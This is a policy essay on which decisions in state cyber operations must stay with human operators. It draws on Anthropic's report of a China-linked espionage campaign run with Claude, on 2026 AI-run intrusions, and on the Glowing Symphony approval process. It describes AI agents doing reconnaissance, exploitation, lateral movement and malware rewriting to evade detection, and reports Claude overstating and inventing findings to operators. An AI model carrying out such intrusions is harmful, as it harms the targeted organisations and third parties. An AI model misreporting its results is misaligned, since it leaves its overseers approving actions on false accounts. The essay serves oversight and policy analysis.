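# Which decisions in a state cyber operation must stay with human operators

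## The decisions in an intrusion and the ways a human can hold them

A state cyber operation is an intrusion into computer systems that a government carries out or has others carry out for it. Its purpose may be to collect information, to affect the target, for example by deleting data or stopping a machine, or to remove something, such as malware that criminals have planted. For most of the history of these operations, people made nearly all the decisions, and their software followed specific instructions, such as to scan certain addresses or deliver a piece of code. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes such a tool as a passive instrument of its operator's intent.

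An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a given goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and tools. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a loop in which the model writes a plan, picks a tool such as a web browser or a program it runs, uses it, evaluates the result and decides on the next step. It can chain dozens of actions this way without human input. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser by itself. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion, though it struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. Newer models have come out since. Governments already face such agents. Taiwan has reported an AI-assisted attack in which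 China-linked groups are the suspects, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

An agent can now do most of the work of an intrusion, and much of that work consists of making decisions. Whether a decision must still stay with a person depends a good deal on what is being decided.

### From choosing a target to getting out

In 2016 Rob Joyce, who then led the US National Security Agency unit that breaks into foreign networks, described his team's method at a security conference. The Register (2016) reported six stages: reconnaissance, initial exploitation, establishing persistence, installing tools, moving laterally, and collecting and extracting data. ABC News reported from the same talk that these stages begin after the team has picked its target. ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of intruders' behaviour from the American research organisation MITRE, divides the work into fifteen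 "tactics", from reconnaissance to "impact". Neither list includes choosing the target or ending the operation. Both are for defenders, who don't see those decisions being made, but the two decisions matter as much to the question of human judgment as the stages between them.

Choosing a target means deciding whose systems to enter and why, and good work later in the operation cannot correct a mistake made here. The choice can be wrong because the intelligence is old, an address has changed hands, or the machine also serves uninvolved people. It can also be a political mistake, if the intrusion succeeds but the victim turns out to be a government whose goodwill mattered more than the information obtained.

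In reconnaissance, the next stage, operators learn which machines, people and programs the target has. They decide what to probe and how much noise to make, since too much warns the defender. They may also map the target wrongly, for example by recording a clinic's server as an army's. This error is harder to notice, and everyone who approves a later step relies on the map.

Then someone picks an exploit, a method or piece of code that uses a flaw in software to gain access or control. An attacker gives up little by using a publicly known flaw, but the target may have repaired it. An exploit for a flaw that the software's maker does not know about is far more likely to work, but a defender who catches it can study and copy it. As long as a government keeps such a flaw secret, everyone else who runs the software stays exposed. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer,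 Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US Army's cyber research institute at West Point, lists judgment about exposing tools and weighing the risk that the victim identifies the attacker as demands that no current benchmark for agents is designed to measure.

At entry, an operation moves from planning to acting against someone else's computer, usually across a border. The decision is whether to break into a particular machine now. An exploit can crash its target or open the wrong machine. Once inside, the intruder also decides what to install and how long to stay. If a government leaves a backdoor, anyone else who finds it can use it.

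The first machine an intruder enters is rarely the one that matters, so the intruder moves from it to others, which is called lateral movement. MITRE distinguishes intruders who install their own remote-access tools from those who use legitimate passwords with the network's own software, which may be stealthier. The decision about which machine to enter next, and with whose account, repeats perhaps hundreds of times. Each step looks small, but together they can take an operation out of the approved network and into a supplier's or a third country's.

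Once the operation reaches its target, it either collects data or causes an effect. In collection, the decision is what to copy, and the usual failure is taking far more private data than the purpose requires. Agents may make some of this choice too. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes small AI models left on a compromised system that would sort the data there and send back only what seems most valuable. When the operation causes an effect, such as disabling a server, the danger is that something else may depend on that server in a way nobody mapped.

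The last decision, termination, covers when to stop, what to remove and whether to keep a way back in. Software that nobody stops may keep spreading. *When AI Runs the Operations* argues that cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation partly because human operators were in charge and could pause, redirect or abort them.

### In, on and out of the loop

Each of these moments is a decision point, meaning that different choices have different legal, political or human consequences. There are three levels of human involvement at a decision point. With a human *in the loop*, the system stops and proceeds only if the human approves. With a human *on the loop*, it proceeds by itself while the human watches and can intervene. With the human *out of the loop*, it proceeds and nobody can intervene in time.

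People often apply these labels to a whole system, which causes confusion. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, a volume from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, treat autonomy as specific to a function, so the same system can be highly autonomous in one task and not at all in another. Their example is Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant and came to light in 2010. It needed human help to get into the plant's computers, but then manipulated data there without instructions from its creators.

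An operation with an AI agent could use all three arrangements in one afternoon. The agent maps the target from outside while an operator watches the log (on the loop). It finds a usable flaw, stops, and waits for an officer to approve the exploit (in the loop). Then it places a small program on a part of the network with no outside connection, and nobody can reach the program while it searches for one particular machine (out of the loop). People can also re-enter partway through. In the 2025 espionage campaign run with Anthropic's model Claude, they had to come back to check whether stolen credentials worked, according to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*.

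The middle arrangement is the one where it is hardest to tell whether a person is really overseeing the system. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes five autonomy levels for security work, counts a person as oversight only if they are competent in the task and have the necessary information and enough time to decide. By that standard, an operator who needs ten minutes to understand a command that takes effect in one second is out of the loop for that command, even if they have a stop button.

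The technology does not by itself make an agent pause at the right places. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) compared 47 offensive agent systems with 35 defensive ones. The offensive systems clustered at a high level of autonomy and largely ran without human approval, while most of the defensive ones kept people more closely involved. The survey is weak evidence about what governments do with their own tools, but it suggests that anyone who wants an agent to stop before a given decision has to build that stop in.

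*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) addresses where an agent should stop for a human decision. It assumes that nobody can approve every action in a long chain, so it recommends human decisions at defined points, according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. It would also relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This applies only partly to intrusions, because an agent's record of moving cleanly through twenty networks shows its ability but is little evidence that anyone should enter another.

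### Broad and specific approval

Knowing that a human approved something is of little use without knowing what they approved. The approval may cover a campaign against a rival's military supply system, a class of targets such as all of a ministry's mail servers, one machine, or one command on that machine. Broader approvals usually come with approved limits, which are the targets, systems, methods, effects and period that a human has authorised in advance.

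How broad can advance approval be before it is no longer a decision about the case at hand? The legal scholar Tim McFarland, writing in Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, imagines a cyber weapon that carries a description of a certain type of database and damages any system that matches. He argues that the weapon's developers, not the weapon, selected the targets when they wrote the description. Autonomy is therefore, in his view, a form of human control applied in advance instead of in real time. He extends this argument to software that adapts and learns, because the learning also serves the purpose its operator gave it.

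This seems right about whose tool the weapon is and who answers for it, but it overlooks that the developers chose only a category of target. None of them looked at the specific database that matched on a given day and asked whether damaging it was worth the consequences. An AI agent removes the human further from that judgment, because the human may supply only a goal in a sentence or two and leave the agent to work out what counts as a match.

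Most of the disagreement about human control concerns the decisions made during an intrusion. Hardly anyone proposes that an agent should pick its country's adversaries or that an officer should approve each keystroke. Liivoja and Väljataga point out that having an operator second-guess every step would defeat the purpose of an autonomous system, which is to be faster and more precise than people. Constant approval may also involve little human judgment, meaning a person's own assessment of the facts and reasons. An operator who has already clicked "approve" two hundred times that day may no longer be assessing each step.

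Broad approval has the opposite weakness. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for reaching its goal, produces agents that are indifferent to the means. If so, approving only a goal is risky, and the limits have to cover routes and tools as well as targets. Raising the rank of the approver does not solve this. *When AI Runs the Operations* proposes executive-level authorisation, with a written risk assessment, for high-risk American operations that use the most capable agents. That would make top officials responsible, but a president or cabinet secretary is unlikely to know what runs on a given server.

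### Four senses of "must"

"A human must make this decision" can mean at least four different things, and arguments about cyber operations tend to slide between them.

Sometimes the law specifies who must make a decision. If a statute requires a minister's approval, a machine's approval is void, however well the machine reasons.

Some legal rules require an assessment that a machine may be unable to make, without specifying who must make it. The usual examples are rules that require weighing one harm against another. Liivoja and Väljataga read such rules as placing the duty on people and states, who may entrust the assessment to a system that is technically able to make it. If the system is not able, a person has to decide beforehand, intervene in real time, restrict the environment the system runs in, or combine these. The need for human involvement therefore depends on the state of the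 technology, and it could lapse for some assessments as models improve.

Military doctrine or government policy may also assign a decision to a certain officer. That binds the people in the organisation, but a new directive can change it without a change in the law. Dotterrer and colleagues observe that rules of engagement, operational authorities and oversight requirements all developed on the assumption that humans act. This assumption is weaker than a requirement, because it shows whom the drafters expected to act but not whether they would have objected to someone or something else doing so.

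Finally, one can argue on ethical grounds that a person should make any decision to cause serious harm, even where no law requires it and even if a machine would choose better. People dispute whether law or ethics demands this, and diplomacy has not resolved the question. UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026 left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

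### Which law applies

Most of the detailed rules on peacetime espionage are in domestic law. No general treaty forbids states to spy on one another. The spying state's statutes determine who may authorise an intrusion, and the target state's criminal law normally prohibits it. Lawyers disagree about when breaking into a computer abroad only to copy data also violates international law.

International law restricts effects in peacetime more firmly. The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, and customary law bans coercive intervention in another state's affairs. Many governments also recognize a duty to respect sovereignty, though some, including Britain, doubt that this is a separate rule for cyberspace. Liivoja and Väljataga stress that, where the duty applies, an inadvertent breach is still a breach. An agent that strays into a third country's network could therefore put its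 government in breach even if no one chose to enter that network.

In war, the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law) limits what the parties may attack and how much harm to civilians they may accept. It defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, but states and scholars dispute which cyber operations qualify. A single intrusion can pass from one body of law to another because operators can use the same access for spying and later for sabotage.

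### An invented operation

Suppose a military cyber unit tells an AI agent to disable a server abroad that schedules fuel and spare parts for another state's army. The two states may or may not be at war.

The agent finds the server well protected from outside. It also finds a civilian company that supplies hospitals with dialysis equipment, sells some of the same goods to the army, and has a connection into the army's logistics network. While probing the company's ordering website, the agent discovers an unreported flaw in software that thousands of other firms use, including some in the agent's own country. The flaw would let the agent into the company's systems, and from there it could go on to the server. It could also shut down the company's systems, which would make it harder for the army to restore its schedules and would interrupt deliveries to the hospitals.

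Five decisions arise:

1. **The target.** An officer named this server. Would "the army's logistics systems" have been specific enough, with the agent left to pick the machine?
2. **The route.** Nobody mentioned the supplier. Does permission to reach the server include permission to pass through a civilian company on which hospitals depend?
3. **The flaw.** May the agent use what it has found, or does it have to stop so that someone can weigh the cost to everybody else who runs the software?
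4. **The harm.** Does anyone have to confirm the order just before the server goes down, and who, if anyone, may add the supplier's systems to it?
5. **The end.** The server is down, and the agent still has access to the supplier, which would be useful if the army repaired the server next week. Who decides that the operation is over, and who makes sure that nothing stays behind?

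## The 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude and its human approvals

In 2025 a group of real spies had to decide how much to leave to an AI agent, as the officer in the invented operation does. Their choices are known in some detail because they ran the operation on Claude, a commercial AI model, and Anthropic, the company that makes it, could see what they asked it to do.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign run with Claude Code, a tool that lets the Claude model write and run software as an agent. Anthropic called the group behind it GTG-1002 and described it as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic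 noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts as it found them.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. That figure measures effort and is a poor guide to who made the decisions, because someone who spends a minute picking a target and leaves the rest to an agent has made the most important choice while doing almost none of the work. The points where the campaign stopped and waited for a person are a better guide. In a shorter account published with the full report, Anthropic counted "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each campaign.

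### Where the campaign waited for a person

People chose the targets. An operator entered a target into software the group had built beforehand, which divided the work into tasks, assigned them to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. Anthropic's account does not describe Claude proposing an organisation to attack.

Claude then did the reconnaissance on several targets at once with almost no guidance. It listed hundreds of services and picked out the databases that looked most valuable. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that Claude did not start testing for weaknesses until a person had reviewed its findings.

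The next approval was for exploiting a flaw. Claude looked for flaws, wrote an exploit and produced a report, which an operator read before approving the exploitation. In Anthropic's worked example, the flaw let an outsider make a server send requests on the outsider's behalf. Before writing the report, Claude checked that its exploit worked by waiting for an answering signal. The target's machine had therefore apparently carried out an instruction from Claude before anyone approved exploiting it. This may not matter to a spy, but a lawyer trying to establish when the intrusion began might say that the approval came one step late.

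Once inside, Claude gathered passwords and certificates and worked out which systems they opened. Anthropic says in one passage that people authorised the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and in another that they only reviewed the credentials and authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems". On either account, Claude chose which internal systems to try. Testing a stolen password on a server means logging in to it if the password works, so most of the individual steps from machine to machine had no approval of their own. Anthropic doesn't say who decided which systems were particularly sensitive, and if Claude did, it was also deciding when it needed human approval.

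The last approval was for which data to take. In Anthropic's example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied password hashes (scrambled passwords) and account details, and identified the accounts with the most privileges. It created an extra account as a backdoor, downloaded the results, sorted them by intelligence value and wrote a summary. An operator reviewed the findings and gave approval only after all of this. The approval therefore determined what the group carried off and kept, but it came too late to determine what Claude read and copied inside the network or whether it left a backdoor there.

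Anthropic does not report that anyone decided to end an intrusion. It found signs that the group handed its continuing access to other teams after the first round of collection.

### How many intrusions one person could review

Anthropic gives times for the two worked examples. For finding and using the flaw, Claude needed 1 to 4 hours and the operator 2 to 10 minutes. For the database, Claude needed 2 to 6 hours and the operator 5 to 20 minutes. Suppose a reviewer does nothing else and goes straight from one intrusion to the next. The number of intrusions they can keep running is then the agent's time divided by the reviewer's time:

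| Stage | Agent's work | Human review | Fewest intrusions | Most intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a flaw | 60–240 minutes | 2–10 minutes | 60 ÷ 10 = 6 | 240 ÷ 2 = 120 |
| Extracting a database | 120–360 minutes | 5–20 minutes | 120 ÷ 20 = 6 | 360 ÷ 5 = 72 |

(If the agent sits idle during each review, every result goes up by one.)

The extremes are a little artificial because they pair the agent's shortest run with the longest review, and its longest run with the shortest review. A longer run probably leaves more to read. Pairing short runs with short reviews and long runs with long reviews gives 18 to 30 intrusions per reviewer. GTG-1002 had roughly 30 targets, so in theory one or two people could have handled every approval in the campaign. Klein estimates that this sort of work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

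The calculation rests on two examples, which may not be typical. It leaves out building the software, which Klein called the hardest part and the one that took the most human work. It also assumes that results arrive evenly spaced, when in practice three agents may finish at once and then none for an hour. A reviewer who covered 120 intrusions would be approving one every two minutes for four hours, while trying to remember which company each concerned.

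The larger omission is that the time an approval took doesn't show what the person considered. Two minutes may be enough to judge whether an exploit is likely to work, but it is very little time to find out who else depends on the server. Researchers have begun to test directly how well people supervise agents at this pace.

### Approving on the basis of the agent's summary

Anthropic also found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. For example, it claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. According to Anthropic, the operators therefore had to validate all claimed results carefully. I find this hard to reconcile with reviews of two to ten minutes.

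 Either the checking took time that the two examples leave out, or the operators approved a good deal on trust.

In both examples, the reviewer worked from findings and recommendations written by the same agent whose next step needed approval. If that summary is wrong, the reviewer approves something other than what will happen. Some mistakes soon become obvious. A password that doesn't work fails at the first login, and the operator loses an hour. But a mistake about who owns a machine, or what else relies on it, may never be noticed, because the exploit works just as well on the wrong server. The errors Anthropic describes are of the first kind. Mistakes about ownership or dependencies could also have occurred without the group or Anthropic noticing.

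A summary can also mislead when everything in it is true. In the invented operation, the agent could accurately describe the dialysis company as "a supplier to the army with a connection to the target network", and a busy officer would probably approve. An approver who has to answer for the harm needs a source of facts besides the agent's account, such as the raw logs or a separate check of what the machine does.

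### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Nearly everything public about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic, which sells the model used in the campaign. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in the ATT&CK catalogue, attributes the campaign to an actor with a "likely China nexus", but the entry draws on Anthropic's report, so it is not independent confirmation.

The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let others look for the same intruder, and that the techniques were all off the shelf. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs and had not wanted to release them publicly. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but pointed out that outsiders still didn't know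 how often humans had to intervene or how reliable the outputs were. This gap is more serious for the question of human control. Anthropic lists the approval points and gives some times, but it has published no log showing how often operators refused approval.

Others doubted Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, called the campaign "a hybrid model" in which humans supervised the critical decisions. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the story plausible in many parts but probably overstated. Anthropic's position is closer to theirs than its headline suggests, since Anthropic's Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was not fully automatic. Dotterrer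 and colleagues go further than Anthropic by calling the campaign the first documented autonomous cyber attack.

If the sceptics are right, people made more of the decisions than Anthropic thinks, and the list of approval points is too short. But the operators are unlikely to have approved each action. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the corrected rate is far too high for anyone to approve requests one at a time.

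The attribution to China is also somewhat uncertain. Anthropic states it with "high confidence". Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that would suit China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it could build its own, and suggested that the group wanted to be seen. If so, the way it worked in this campaign may not show how it works when it wants to stay hidden.

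### Operations in 2026

Anthropic's next threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out in September 2026 and covered activity from December 2025 to August 2026. This time the company published indicators of compromise but, as Martin (2026) observed in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, gave no broader figures on how much misuse it detects. In November Google described an attack system it named exploit_agent, which ran with no human in the loop.

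| Operation | Who ran it | What people decided | What ran without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Spies with links to the Russian state | Each target; changes to the workflows | Rebuilding malware that defenders had detected; renewing stolen access |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | Direction of the research; hands-on intrusions | Searching for unknown flaws; repeated scanning; collecting public documents |
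| GTG-50014 | Criminals with suspected links to the ShinyHunters extortion group | General goals; extortion | Nearly all the work in one 34-hour theft of access tokens |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminals | A written scope for each target | Testing and exploiting web applications |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | The political cause and its targets | Much of the reconnaissance and code review |
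| exploit_agent | Russian-speaking operators | Setting up the system | Finding a flaw, writing the exploit and using it |

Only one of these six, GTG-20006, is attributed to a state. Anthropic considers its activity consistent with that of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Anthropic calls GTG-10007 an espionage operation and notes that its collection matched state intelligence priorities, but names no government behind it.

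The Russian operators chose the targets, more than 20 organisations, but automated several other decisions that people had made in GTG-1002's campaign or that had not come up there. When a security product recognised their malware, agents rewrote it until nothing detected it. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens and copied victims' cloud storage without human involvement. This changes the decision about when to stop, because access continues until someone remembers to end it.

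In GTG-10007, software also made some of the decisions about what to scan. The operators chose which sectors to scan first, and each round's findings added targets for the next. After a few rounds, the list could include organisations that no person had considered.

Anthropic concludes that humans have "retained the decisions that matter most to them", including choosing targets, reviewing results and deciding how to make money from the findings. It adds that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a human directed every step. So more approvals did not mean less harm, because the people giving them wanted the intrusions to succeed.

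The case Google reported had no human approvals. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes how exploit_agent compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security update, identified the flaw the update fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it against machines that had not yet been updated. Two months earlier, Google had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets. Investigators found victims' data on the operators' server, much of it apparently from French media, entertainment and education websites, but Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had compromised.

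Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google named no group or state, and described the operators as Russian-speaking because of comments in the code. One comment showed where to enter the keys for the AI models when setting up the system. So people were still involved at the beginning, and the concentration on French sites suggests that they may also have chosen a category of victim. The system would then be much like the weapon Tim McFarland imagined, whose developers describe a type of target and leave the matching to the software. The same Google report mentions a group with links to China that was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage.

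### Why the operators kept these approvals

Anthropic does not report why GTG-1002 required human approval where it did, but the reasons were probably practical. Only the operators knew what their superiors wanted to learn, so they named the targets. Exploitation may alert a defender, and a careless attempt can lose the group its access. Claude's mistakes made it worth checking credentials before relying on them, and someone had to decide which stolen data was worth having.

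The group's approvals did not require it to consider anyone else. It had no separate approval for leaving a backdoor that others might find, or for reading the records of people who were of no interest to it. A legal system might well require a person to decide on those steps, but an operator has little reason of their own to pause before taking them.

Operators who keep approvals only because they are useful will drop them when they stop being useful. A more reliable model needs less checking. An operator who attacks many websites through known flaws and doesn't mind leaving obvious traces may not need to check the agent's work, which is roughly how exploit_agent worked. A legal duty to obtain a minister's or a judge's approval would apply however reliable the agent was and however little the operator gained from asking.

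The records are not enough to establish whether GTG-1002 had such a duty. If Chinese rules required an official to authorise the campaign, the approval probably came before an operator entered the first target, and Anthropic could not have seen it.

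## Operation Glowing Symphony and American approval of targets

Operation Glowing Symphony was an attack by Cyber Command, the US military's headquarters for operations in computer networks, on the online media of Islamic State (ISIS), the jihadist group that then held parts of Iraq and Syria. GTG-1002's operators stopped for approvals that helped them spy, but the American officials who approved Glowing Symphony in 2016 also had to consider allies, other agencies and civilians whose data was stored alongside ISIS's. The operation predates AI agents, so people carried it out themselves, but few other cases show in such detail how a government decides which servers its operators may damage. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, and the news site Motherboard obtained many of the planning papers, heavily redacted, and several participants have talked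 to reporters.

### From ten accounts to a target list

The idea for Operation Glowing Symphony came from a Marine reservist identified only as Neil. In WNYC's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS* (2019), he describes spending months tracing ISIS videos and magazines back to their uploaders. He found that the group managed its worldwide distribution through ten core accounts and servers. Operators got into the network with a phishing email, looked for administrators' passwords, and mapped what those passwords gave them access to.

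The resulting list was organised by person. Each numbered entry covered one member of the media operation, such as an editor or a graphic designer, and the accounts and internet addresses that analysts had tied to him. By the night of the attack, the list filled a sheet of paper three feet by seven.

The ten core servers and accounts were spread around the world, outside Syria and Iraq, on commercial machines that also held other customers' data. Before attacking them, the operators had to show defence officials and members of Congress that they could delete ISIS material without touching anything else. They spent months proving this on small missions, including one against ISIS content on a server that also held something as vital as hospital records. These missions were good evidence that the method worked, but weaker evidence that it would work on servers the team had not yet examined,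 where the host might have arranged its customers' data differently.

### The people who had to agree

U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* sets out most of the approval process. A targeting board with representatives of other military commands first confirmed that ISIS was a valid military target. The plan then went to the Justice Department. Each offensive mission also needed a "strike package" of four documents:

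- an assessment of what intelligence and technical advantage the mission would gain or lose
- a political-military assessment
- a legal review
- a concept of operations, which is the plan itself

Under a 2007 agreement, the military also had to "deconflict" its targets with the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies, which meant checking whether a mission would disrupt their work.

The board's decision covered all of ISIS, but permission to act applied only to particular "target elements". Cyber Command reported afterwards that it had struck only the elements approved for action. The public version doesn't define an element, but the list on the wall suggests that it was something like an account, an address or a server.

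These checks produced disagreement. *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* (Volz, 2020) reports that at least one agency formally refused to agree, and quotes a former official who called part of the argument "a classic debate of collect vs destroy". Cyber Command might want to close an ISIS account that an intelligence agency was secretly reading. The commander of Cyber Command couldn't settle all the objections and took them to the Secretary of Defense. Committees of deputy and then full cabinet members changed the plan, and the operation went ahead as they had agreed. A later Cyber Command report lists the Secretary's approval among its appendices.

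In *The American way of cyber warfare and the case of ISIS* (2019), JD Work, who teaches cyber conflict at the Marine Corps University, sees "a remarkable degree of restraint" in the released papers. Work points to the legal reviews, rehearsals and assessments of possible blowback. The papers show that officials had to carry out these reviews, but are less informative about how well officials did them. Cyber Command admitted that staff struggled to produce political-military assessments of the target elements on time, and that other agencies also had trouble meeting the deadline. An official with many assessments due may read them much as GTG-1002's reviewers read Claude's reports.

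### Whether to tell the countries where the servers stood

The most heated argument was over whether to warn other governments. Nakashima (2017) reports in *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate* that the Pentagon listed about 35 countries outside Iraq and Syria that might host ISIS material. The heads of the CIA, the FBI and the State Department, along with the Director of National Intelligence, wanted to warn those governments, especially allies, because they feared losing cooperation on policing and intelligence. Germany was a particular concern because it had fallen out with the United States a few years earlier over disclosures that American spies had intercepted the German chancellor's calls.

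Defense Secretary Ashton Carter and his commanders replied that their existing authority did not require them to notify other countries, that the operation would do no collateral harm, and that a warning might leak to ISIS. The dispute took weeks, and Cyber Command, which had planned to start at the end of September, started in November. The United States notified about 15 countries and acted in five or six.

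Both sides had a point. Notifying an ally increases the risk of a leak, and deleting a propaganda video from a rented server is about as mild as an attack can be. But one former official asked how Americans would react if an ally did the same to servers in the United States without warning. Weighing these concerns requires someone who knows what the government wants from Germany that year and who is in a position to ask for it, which an operator can't learn by examining the server more closely.

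### The order to begin and the decisions after it

*Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018) arranges the released orders by date and places the formal authorisation on 8 November 2016. On the night of the attack, four teams at Fort Meade in Maryland waited for Neil to say "Fire".

By then his superiors had decided whether to attack, whom and where, so his order determined only when the attack began. It would still have been the last chance for anyone to stop it. Neil told the reporters that officials had wanted to look him in the eye and ask whether the plan would work. "Every time, I had to say yes, no matter what I thought," he said. Neil was in fact confident, but an approver learns very little from the assurance of someone who feels unable to say no.

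Once the attack started, the operators made some decisions themselves. Early on, one team had to answer a security question about the name of an ISIS member's pet, and 20 or 30 later targets depended on getting past it. An analyst at the back of the room, who had studied the man for a year, called out "1-2-5-7", the answer the man used for everything, and it worked. The team didn't need a cabinet committee's approval because the account was already on the target list and the guess changed only how they got in. An agent could reasonably be free to make the same kind of decision.

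Operators had more freedom in later phases. They slowed downloads, dropped connections and locked people out of accounts, so that ISIS members would blame their own technicians or one another. Operators also suggested draining phone batteries and inserting pictures into videos. A planning review from October 2016 included considerations for approving a technique or tactic, so approval covered at least some methods as well as targets. It isn't public who approved the later techniques, or whether each needed its own approval.

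The first approval lasted 30 days, and Cyber Command had extended the operation by July 2017. Its checklist for the attack required an update to headquarters every six hours, with exceptions for internal disagreement, a change in the mission's parameters, or a call from elsewhere in the military to stop. That interval is reasonable when a person types each command, but an agent making two requests a second would make 43,200 between updates.

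The attack's effectiveness is disputed. Nakashima reports that after about a month, intelligence officers judged its impact short-lived because ISIS had restored the content or moved it to new servers. Participants told NPR that most of the media servers were down six months later. A private analyst saw a dip in propaganda, but it began in mid-October, before the attack, and ISIS was also losing territory and media staff in the physical war. The move to new servers matters more for approval, because a list of servers that takes months to approve will soon be out of date if the target can rent another machine in an afternoon.

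### Presidential directives since 2012

Glowing Symphony took place while Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) was in force. President Obama signed the secret directive in October 2012, and it leaked the following year. The directive, titled *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, defines a cyber effect broadly enough to include manipulating or destroying information on a computer, so deleting a video counts as one.

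PPD-20 required the president's specific approval for any cyber operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These were loss of life, significant retaliation against the United States, significant damage to property, serious harm to foreign policy or serious economic impact. The head of the department that wanted to run the operation decided whether any of these was likely, so a person had to judge whether the president's approval was needed.

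The directive also required officials to make all reasonable efforts to identify the owners and locations of the targets and related infrastructure, and anyone else the operation might affect. They had to obtain the consent of countries where they expected effects, unless an exception applied. One exception covered military action that the president had approved and the Secretary of Defense had ordered, provided that agencies coordinated on "targets, geographic areas, levels of effect, and degrees of risk". The Pentagon may have had this kind of exception in mind in 2016, but the authority it used is blacked out in the papers.

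The Secretary of Defense, or another department head with suitable authority, could act against an imminent threat without waiting for the president, so the decision still rested with someone at or near cabinet rank. The action had to be defensive, nonlethal, limited in scope and unlikely to have significant consequences.

In August 2018 President Trump replaced these rules for military operations with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). Volz reports that frustration over Glowing Symphony was one of the motives. The memorandum is classified, and Congress did not see it for more than a year. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the Pentagon's top lawyer has said publicly that it allows "the delegation of well-defined authorities to the Secretary of Defense" for time-sensitive operations. Outsiders don't know what "well-defined" means. It could mean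 a named adversary, a list of countries, a type of effect or all of these.

The Biden administration reviewed the memorandum and, according to SC Media's *Reduced DOD cyber oversight criticized*, moved to give the State Department a role in decisions. Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, objected that this would bring other agencies into the middle of the "execution phase". His complaint was about timing as much as authority, since agencies can settle objections to a country or a class of targets before an operation starts, but can only object to a server discovered during the operation while it is running.

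The second Trump administration planned to review NSPM-13 as part of its new cyber strategy, according to Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*. The result of that review is not publicly established. *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI*, from the American privacy group EPIC, explains that such directives stay in force across presidencies unless replaced and that the government may keep them secret, so a change might never become public. The counterterrorism strategy that Trump signed in May 2026 includes offensive cyber operations among its responses to terrorism, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US lists offensive cyberattacks in counterterrorism strategy* (2026).

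In a newer memorandum, on 12 August 2026, Trump ordered a programme in which private American companies will carry out surveillance and attacks against foreign criminal organisations for the government. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, reports that the programme's directors, chosen by the Justice and Homeland Security departments, must review and approve every "operations package". A company needs written approval before it causes an effect. It must also notify the government if it comes to believe that an approved operation may kill someone or amount to an armed attack.

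This is stricter than anything public about NSPM-13, but it doesn't specify how much one package may cover, which could be a single server or a whole criminal network. The memorandum also requires the programme to use automation to streamline its work, which could mean software that sorts paperwork or recommends approval. Much of the procedure is in a classified annex.

### What Congress requires

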